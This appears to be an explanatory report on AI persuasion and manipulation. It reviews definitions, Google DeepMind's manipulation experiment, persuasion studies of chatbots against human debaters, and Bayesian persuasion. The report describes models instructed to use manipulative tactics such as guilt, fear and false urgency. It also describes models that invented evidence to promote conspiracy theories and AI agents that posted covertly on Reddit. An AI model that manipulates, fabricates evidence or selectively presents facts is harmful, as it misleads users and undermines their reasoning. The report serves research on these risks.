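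El-Sayed and colleagues also use "mechanism" first for psychological processes and later for a model's own functions and attributes. The six rows include both kinds, such as trust, which is a state of the user, and personalisation, which is something the system does. In the bridge example, showing the voter only two of the four inspection reports was cherry-picking by the search tool, an intermediate risk. The forged photograph was deception, a higher risk. The chatbot's explanation of what rust stains mean fits no row, because the map lists contributors to harmful persuasion and sound argument is not among them.

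Methods for reducing harm suit some mechanisms much better than others. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, can try to get a model to gaslight them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has trained language models to recognise fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation (setting "us" against "them"), and developers could use such detectors to filter a model's replies or penalise the model during training. Instructing the model in writing to avoid certain tactics is easier to implement but fragile. For deception, researchers have looked for signs of lying in a model's internal activity, but their methods have had serious limitations so far.

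Jigsaw's three tactics all come from the row of manipulative strategies, which leave traces in the wording. Flattery is harder to deal with because raters may reward it without noticing, a problem Barnes saw in training on feedback. Omissions leave no trace in the wording. El-Sayed and colleagues left remedies for individual features to later work.

### Does the dividing line hold?

Daniel Susser, a co-author of the map, had already defined manipulation in a 2019 paper with Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. They defined it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. El-Sayed and colleagues quote that paper's description of manipulation as intentional and covert, but their own definition does not require it to be intentional or covert.

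Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives good reasons to drop covertness from the definition of manipulation. Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families.

- **Bypassing reason.** Manipulation gets round a person's deliberation. Hidden influence belongs here. It covers misdirection and subliminal messages, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is going on.
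- **Trickery.** The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason, as Iago does to Othello. Nagging is again a problem, because it can work without any trick.
- **Pressure.** The manipulator makes refusal costly without going as far as coercion, like a doctor who lets a patient know that turning down a drug will upset him. This covers nagging and peer pressure but leaves out Iago.

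Writers disagree about which account of manipulation is the most influential. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, say it is hidden influence, although they think that account can mislead. *Interpersonal Manipulation* identifies it as trickery, an account it rejects. Noggle has tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to nagging makes a different kind of mistake from someone who believes something false, because she acts against her own better judgement. Other philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than picking out the feature people object to and asking whether it really is objectionable. That seems the best defence of a map like Google DeepMind's, since a developer can object to gaslighting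 without a theory of manipulation.

But emotional influence is not always manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body can move people who learn nothing new from them, and few would call the pictures manipulation. A frightening message counts as fearmongering only if it exaggerates the danger, so whoever classifies it has to know how large the danger is. A chatbot's warning to the voter that the old bridge could kill her is manipulation if the bridge is sound and useful if it isn't.

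Framing raises a different difficulty, because philosophers haven't agreed on which framings are manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon has to mention one figure first, and some people conclude that choosing the order deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. Without a consensus, "intermediate" is probably the most defensible risk rating for the whole row.

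It is also unclear whether a machine can manipulate at all, because many definitions depend on what is in the manipulator's mind. In Noggle's early version of the trickery account, for example, manipulators try to instil beliefs or emotions that they regard as faulty. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this definition works well for a fraudster who uses a chatbot as a tool, but that most people think AI systems lack intentions. It also suggests that unintended manipulation may be the greater risk.

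Michael Klenk's account may suit machines better. Klenk thinks manipulators are careless, meaning they don't care whether their method shows the other person any good reasons. A model trained purely to win approval would come close to this, since its training doesn't distinguish between approval earned with reasons and approval gained in other ways. It is again debatable whether a machine can be careless, but El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question by defining manipulation by its means and likely effects.

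### Two approaches that need no list of tactics

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) study systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Suppose a video service trains its recommendation system to keep people watching. The system might learn to start users on long series, because people who have watched four episodes don't like to feel they wasted their time. Carroll and colleagues would ask about four things in this case.

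- **Incentives.** Does changing the user increase the reward that the system receives in training? A diagram of what affects the reward can show this. But a system may never act on an incentive, and it can also do something manipulative by accident.
- **Intent.** Can one understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective? Carroll and colleagues make no claim about machine minds. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts so as to keep its influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.
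- **Covertness.** Do users know how the system is trying to change them? Asking them is unreliable, partly because the question itself can prompt a yes.
- **Harm.** Are users worse off than they would have been? People's tastes change anyway, and it is unclear what the comparison should be. It might be a random feed, a competitor's service or no service at all.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a final definition of manipulation. They think covertness is probably necessary, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This seems too simple, because a person can see through a guilt trip, resent it and give in anyway without facing anything like a threat. They argue more convincingly that harm is hard to leave out of the definition. If all intentional influence counted as manipulation, a program that chooses maths exercises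 to help children learn would be manipulating them.

The map lists flattery as a feature to look for. Analysing incentives adds to this because it may predict which systems will learn to flatter, and a developer could then change the reward before the behaviour appears.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines both terms by a statement's effect on the person who receives it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. In these conditions she has been shown all the relevant public information and has enough time to think about it, but she doesn't have to reason perfectly.

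The bridge voter began at 20%, which was 16 percentage points below the 36% she would have reached by reading all four inspection reports. The search tool showed her only the two reports of cracks and took her to 69%, which is 33 points above that informed view. By Tarsney's definition the tool deceived her, although both reports were genuine. A tool that showed her a single report of cracks would have taken her to 43%, only 7 points from her informed view, and would not have deceived her even though it left out three reports. Applying the definition doesn't require deciding whether cherry-picking is manipulative or establishing intent.

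No one has to determine the bridge's actual condition either. Tarsney deliberately avoids an objective standard. If the only aim were to give people well-founded beliefs, an AI could hide evidence about vaccine side effects to convince them, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney doesn't want developers or regulators to have that kind of freedom.

The two approaches give different results in a case from Noggle's survey. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. El-Sayed and colleagues would find process harm here. Tarsney would presumably find no manipulation, because the friend led her to a choice she would endorse on reflection. Noggle finds it plausible that the friend did right on balance but that an honest method would still have been better, which is a reason to keep process harm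 as a separate category. Tarsney has a good example for the other side, in which people might believe a very trustworthy AI without stopping to think, which bypasses their deliberation, and still end up with wise beliefs.

The main drawback of Tarsney's standard is the amount of work needed to apply it. Evaluators would have to measure what people believe at the start, after talking to the AI, and after proper study of the question, then repeat this for many people and topics. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for one model, and developers can easily make many variants of each model. Tarsney therefore proposes having other AI systems flag misleading statements and add context, and requiring a record of which model and prompt produced a text.

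### The experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing a person's ability to reason, which makes intention part of the definition again. This isn't a problem in the experiment, because the researchers wrote the aim into the model's instructions.

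Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they compared two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups of roughly equal size.

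- **Cards.** The control group read six cards that favoured one side. They had no contact with the AI.
- **Hidden goal.** These people exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had instructions to win them over to one side but not to deceive them or invent information.
- **Manipulation prompt.** These people had the same kind of conversation, but the instructions told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics.

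Afterwards participants marked their view again and had two chances to act on it. One was free, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. For the other, they could give up some of a bonus payment to support a campaign group or get a trial supply of the supplement, or stake an extra $1 on their investment plan. Participants made these choices believing that the money was at stake. The researchers explained at the end that the groups, funds and supplements did not exist and that nobody had invested anything.

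In the table, a belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint towards the side that the cards or the AI favoured. It "strengthened" if the person already leaned that way and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Manipulation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
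| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preference flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
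| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. The cards may be part of the reason, since the health cards were reviews by other users and were more effective than the cards in the other two areas. Participants in India strengthened their beliefs about policy and health less often than those in the other countries, yet they were more willing to sign up or pay.

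To measure how often the model tried to manipulate people, another AI model checked every response in the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, raising doubts about other people or institutions, raising doubts about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under the manipulation prompt and in 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal and no instruction to use these tactics.

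Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of such attempts propensity and their effect on people efficacy. Propensity more than tripled under the manipulation prompt, but efficacy on policy barely changed, and none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of the model. The cues may still have had some effect, because with about 500 people in each group for flipped beliefs, the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

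The manipulation prompt did significantly better than the hidden goal on three outcomes outside policy: strengthened preferences in finance, and both belief measures in health. The researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused the difference. In health, people rated the version with the manipulation prompt as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8) and less repetitive, so it may have done better there simply because it was more pleasant to talk to.

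People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations are weak evidence. The researchers corrected them after finding an error in their data filtering, and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. It is also unclear which caused which, since a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

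Cues are hard to count accurately. The AI judge matched the experts' labels on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set full of borderline cases. In a small comparison on those cases, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance, and with lay people even less. Errors like these would make a real link between a cue and its effect harder to detect. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, looked for an existing dataset with labels for rational persuasion and manipulation and found none.

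### What a list of tactics can still do

El-Sayed and colleagues had expected manipulative processes to lead to harmful outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues add that if the two had been closely correlated, developers could have estimated a model's likely impact before release by counting its tactics. The policy results are evidence against relying on that count. A company that cut the cue rate from 30% to 9% would appear to have removed most of the problem, but its model would still change nearly as many minds. Google DeepMind, which has its own threshold for harmful manipulation, would need to measure effects on people separately.

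The experiment tested only a small part of the map, so its result does not refute the map as a whole. The eight cues come mostly from the row of manipulative strategies, and nobody counted flattery, human-like behaviour or personalisation. Cherry-picking was present in every group, including the control group, whose cards were one-sided, so the study can't show how much of the change came from selection. It also can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion very well, because no group talked to an AI that gave a balanced account. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that deception in chatbots increasingly works through defaults, automatic suggestions and ordinary conversation. If they are right, a search for distinct tactics will miss much of this deception.

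There is still a moral reason to count manipulative tactics even if they don't work. Someone who thinks that gaslighting wrongs people whether or not it succeeds will want to know how often a model does it. For that person, it matters that a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate used at least one of the eight cues in 8.8% of its responses. This offers little help to an analyst who wants to know how many people will change their minds or their votes. That analyst may be more interested in the other 91% of responses, which contained none of the cues, because the model still changed more people's views on policy than the cards did.

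## Argument: experiments with persuasive chatbots

In the Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, the model changed opinions even though most of its replies contained no manipulative cue. Larger experiments suggest that much of the persuasive effect comes from facts, or from statements that look like facts.

Like that study, most of these experiments ask people for a rating from 0 to 100 before and after they talk to a persuasive chatbot. The control group usually has a neutral conversation or none. An effect of 10 points means that people who talked to the persuasive chatbot ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the position it argued for than the control group did, not that 10% of them changed sides.

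### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed 707 political statements with 19 language models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions to see which changes increased persuasion most.

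| What the researchers varied | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's basic training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size, with different later training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with simply "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
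| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The third method made a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need access to the largest models or permission from the companies that own them.

The small gain from personalisation is more surprising. The researchers tried three methods, including training on people's age, politics and reasons for their views, and none added more than a point. This counts against the idea that a system could win over everybody by imitating a different persuader for each listener, because tailoring should have helped more if people differed that much in what persuades them.

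Storytelling and other techniques from psychology were less persuasive than facts. Two of them, appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing" (a style of conversation built on listening and shared experience), were less persuasive than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

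In fact-checking, 81% of those claims were rated accurate overall, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. Combining the most persuasive settings gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. In those conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims make a model more persuasive by telling one model to use made-up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product than a cause of persuasion, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

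Counting claims only shows a correlation, but *Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of evidence directly, in conversations meant to talk people out of conspiracy theories. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, only 5.7% of the people who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% in the ordinary version. Telling the AI to be brief halved the number of words and cut the number of claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. So evidence matters a great deal, but a chatbot may not need as much as it usually gives.

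### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

If AI persuades by supplying information, it should have an advantage over people, who type more slowly and can't remember as much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. This is the study that the newsletter Import AI described as superpersuasion.

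The human persuaders included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The top persuader in each expert group could win £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

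| Persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

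Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

The tie shows that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast, but not which of the two mattered, because the researchers restricted both together. It also suggests that the advantage might not carry over to speech. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few listeners would sit through that several times in a row.

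Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive, but they offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Letting each claim add a little would be reasonable if the claims were independent. Suppose the voter in the bridge example starts out 20% confident that the bridge is unsafe and hears five weak points, each only 1.2 times as likely to be available if it is unsafe. Together they multiply her odds by about 2.5, which raises her confidence to 38%. But a chatbot that argues for one side has picked its points and could have found five weak points for the other side too, so a voter who knows this should change her mind much less.

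Each additional claim also seems to matter less as the number of claims grows. In the 2025 experiments, each claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. In the 2026 study, going from 12 to 37 claims was associated with a gain of about 4 points, or less than 0.2 per claim. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have counted claims differently, but a shrinking effect would help explain why the brief chatbot in *Just the Facts* lost so little persuasiveness.

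### Actions, and opinions ten months later

The last of the 2026 experiments measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some didn't discuss it. Neither kind of advice changed the amount they gave. The stakes were higher than in the Save the Children experiment, but the conversations also differed, because the advisers were helping people think about a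 gift rather than trying to raise money. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Opinion scores alone may therefore be a poor basis for predicting votes.

Most of the effect on opinions also fades. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, reports slower decay in conversations about immigration, where an effect of 0.36 scale points fell to 0.21 after five weeks. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer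 detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on donations when people received a new £1 to give away.

An effect that lasts ten months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But 1.9 points is small, and people were paid to have the conversations that produced it, which had a median length of 14 minutes. To keep the full effect until election day, a campaign might have to talk to voters repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

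Elections may be harder to influence than single issues. In experiments described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points. About one in ten people in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. A third of the effect on opinions in the United States remained after a month.

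### The same method works for false beliefs

Persuasion through facts might favour the truth, since there should be more good evidence for true claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against it, and in most versions it was allowed to lie. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking.

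| Model and instructions | Belief rose when it promoted the theory | Belief fell when it debunked the theory | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
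| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

The first two rows show no advantage for the truth on average. In the first experiment, people also thought the chatbot promoting the theory gave better arguments and more new information than the debunker, and talking to it raised their trust in AI more. The standard GPT-4o, which has OpenAI's safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories about as readily as the version without them.

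The accuracy instruction cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as told. Often it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Even without an accuracy instruction, OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

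The instruction protects against accidents and careless companies more than against determined liars, who can leave it out. Three of the four newer models also invented evidence when asked to.

Costello and colleagues also found some encouraging results. Debunking was more likely than promotion to produce very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Debunking also had a much larger effect on what participants were willing to share in mock social media posts. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible. When a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims, people who had heard the case for the theory ended up believing it less than they had at the start. However, they received the correction immediately,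 from researchers who admitted having misled them, whereas someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home may never get one.

Everyone in these experiments was unsure about the theory beforehand, so the results provide little evidence about firm believers or people who had never taken the theory seriously.

### Why "argument" is a mixed category

The experiments measure the effect of a whole conversation, which can contain several kinds of influence. Suppose a chatbot tells the voter that rust stains often mean water has reached the steel, that an inspector found cracks, and that engineers condemned the bridge last spring. The first statement is sound reasoning. The second is true, but the chatbot has left out two reports that found no problems. The third is invented. A count of checkable claims would not distinguish among them.

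Many writers consider persuasion by argument more respectable than other kinds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says it differs from manipulation because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Participants in these studies could in principle inspect the reasons, but they weren't good at it. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with people's sense that the persuader had lied (0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

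Conversations without invented evidence can still mislead. In the conversations where GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the version. The model seems to have relied on emphasis and missing context, which fact-checkers can't detect by checking claims one at a time. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok but raised belief in the theories more than either.

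It would therefore be a mistake to treat a 12-point effect as entirely rational persuasion or entirely deception. Estimating the harm requires knowing how much of the effect would remain if the listener heard the missing evidence and the corrections. Tarsney's standard, which compares people's beliefs with the ones they would hold after studying the question properly, requires this measurement, but none of the large experiments made it.

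### Whether warnings help

If people know that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them, they might discount what it tells them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. A second group saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and support rose by 13.1 points. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them, and support rose by only 6.3 points.

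The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Results from other studies differ on whether warnings work. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation offered some protection. But *Just the Facts* found that the AI was not detectably less persuasive when people knew it would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. In a study of 2,500 people, described in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the opinions of participants who used a biased AI writing assistant moved towards its position whether or not the researchers had warned them.

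These results may be compatible. Learning that a campaign told its chatbot to hide its purpose is a reason to suspect the chatbot's evidence, but learning only that someone wants to persuade you is little reason to reject evidence that seems good. The writing assistant may have raised no suspicion because people were using it to write, not listening to it argue. Even in the experiment where disclosure reduced persuasion the most, half of the effect remained after people saw a notice quoting the chatbot's instructions in full.

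### Much smaller effects outside the laboratory

In a field experiment from November 2026, which involved 3,160 people over eight weeks, covert argument moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. One open persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so it allows comparisons between different scales.)

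The most likely explanation is that people who agree to a conversation read and answer the replies and have their own objections addressed, whereas people who come across an argument in daily life can scroll past it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) make a related point about digital media in general, where messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A less persuasive message can therefore have more effect overall if far more people see it.

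The field result is good evidence that a hidden campaign of AI arguments would not quickly transform public opinion. It is much weaker evidence about people who seek out an AI's opinion, because they are already paying attention. Eight weeks of data also can't show what would happen after years of relying on one assistant, and an average over thousands of people is weak evidence about a campaign aimed at a handful of officials.

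Covert experiments with persuasive chatbots are rare, partly because they are hard to run ethically. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI agents post in a Reddit debating forum without authorisation, which caused an outcry. The experiment was discontinued, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics the agents used.

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks making AI persuasive is easier than getting people's attention or shifting views they already hold. Simon expects these two difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. An estimate by Chen and colleagues, which Simon cites, supports this. It puts the cost of AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect from comparing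 the cost of running a chatbot with a canvasser's wages.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections also had trouble getting people into conversations. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million text messages, and a little over 1% of them, about 35,000, led to conversations. If every message had gone to a different voter and every conversation had been as persuasive as the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the average voter on the list would have moved by about 0.15 points.

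There are several good replies to the sceptics. An effect that looks negligible on average can decide a close election. Chatbots should also be compared with other ways of campaigning, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Campaigns have also only just started using chatbots, and a political consultant told CBS News that they were still very much experimenting. The absence of large effects in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that effects will be small in 2030.

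The best reply is that the chatbots people already use don't face the shortage of attention that campaigns do. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites estimates that 8% to 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question. Reaching these people doesn't require sending 3 million text messages. For now, ChatGPT rarely recommends a vote. When 160 users in five states asked it for voting advice shortly before the midterms, it did so in only 2 of 576 answers. But OpenAI chose that restraint, and a company or an intruder that could change the model's instructions would also gain its audience.

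So the bottleneck argument applies well to outsiders who have to find an audience, but poorly to whoever controls a popular assistant. A forecast that used the field result for both would probably underestimate the risk from those who control assistants.

### What happens to argument if anyone can win one

Suppose AI does become far more persuasive than people. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that this could damage even the beliefs that nobody has tried to change. The argument has two premises. AI will become much more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and its training may not make it reliably truthful. If both are right, the spread of convincing AI arguments weakens our warrant for anything we believe because of an argument. (Warrant is roughly what entitles a person to hold a belief.)

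Philosophers call this kind of damage undercutting defeat. If the voter learns that the first inspector wrote the reports without visiting the bridge, she loses her reason for believing it is unsafe, even though she has no new evidence that it is safe. A new inspection that found the bridge sound would instead be evidence against her belief.

Bayes' rule shows how the same could happen to arguments. Suppose the voter meets a convincing argument for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Being convinced then has a strength of 3 and should raise her belief in a claim from 20% to 43%. Now suppose AI can produce a convincing argument for almost anything, so the figures become 95% and 90%. The strength falls to about 1.06, and being convinced should raise her belief only to about 21%. Even a sound argument from an honest engineer should raise it no further if she couldn't tell that argument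 from the others. It would then be reasonable to give every argument a strength of nearly 1, which looked like excessive caution earlier.

The experiments give the second premise some support. GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and people couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* also expresses doubt that the truth would win out, or that setting two AIs to debate each other would reliably fix the problem.

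But the voter loses warrant only if she has nothing to go on except how convincing an argument feels. Often she can have the claim checked, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof or an engineer inspects a bridge. Learning that a model has an accuracy instruction would also restore some of the value of being convinced by it, because GPT-4o with such an instruction was more than twice as good at debunking as at promoting. The damage would be worst in ethics and politics, where there is often little to check, and for people who can't find out what instructions a model has.

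In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, Robin McKenna suggests that some fears about persuasive AI are overblown. McKenna is most concerned that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people use to discuss moral and political questions. This could happen even if every argument were sound. A voter who carefully checked each one would still be choosing among the arguments that a few companies had made easy to find.

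## Selective presentation: what true information can do when someone chooses it

McKenna's worry about the marketplace of arguments applies to evidence too. Whoever decides which facts people see can steer them without lying, and Kokotajlo's "feeder" was a tool for doing so. Economists have worked out how far people can be steered this way when they reason perfectly and know exactly what the person choosing the facts is doing.

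### A prosecutor who hides nothing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if she is at least 50% confident of guilt. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. By law he must report everything his investigation finds, but he decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

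If he investigates nothing, the judge stays at 30% and acquits everybody. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with a test that is imperfect in a particular way. It implicates every guilty defendant and also three out of every seven innocent ones. With 100 defendants, the results look like this:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
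| Test points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 30 innocent people in the first row are three-sevenths of the 70 innocent defendants. Of the 60 people the test implicates, 30 are guilty, so an incriminating result raises the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt to exactly 50%, and she convicts. The other result lowers it to zero. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

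The odds form gives the same answer. The odds of guilt start at 3 to 7. The test always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one three times in seven, so an incriminating result is 7/3 times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Multiplying 3/7 by 7/3 gives even odds, or a 50% chance of guilt. If the test implicated any more innocent people, the judge would put the chance of guilt below 50% and convict no one. If it implicated fewer, the prosecutor would win fewer convictions.

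Hearing the evidence does not make the judge more accurate. She reaches 70 correct verdicts out of 100 (40 acquittals and 30 convictions), the same number she would have reached by acquitting everyone.

Her average confidence doesn't change either. She is 50% confident in six cases out of ten and 0% confident in the other four, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Most of the experiments with persuasive chatbots measured the average change in a rating. By that measure the prosecutor had no effect, although the conviction rate rose from zero to 60%.

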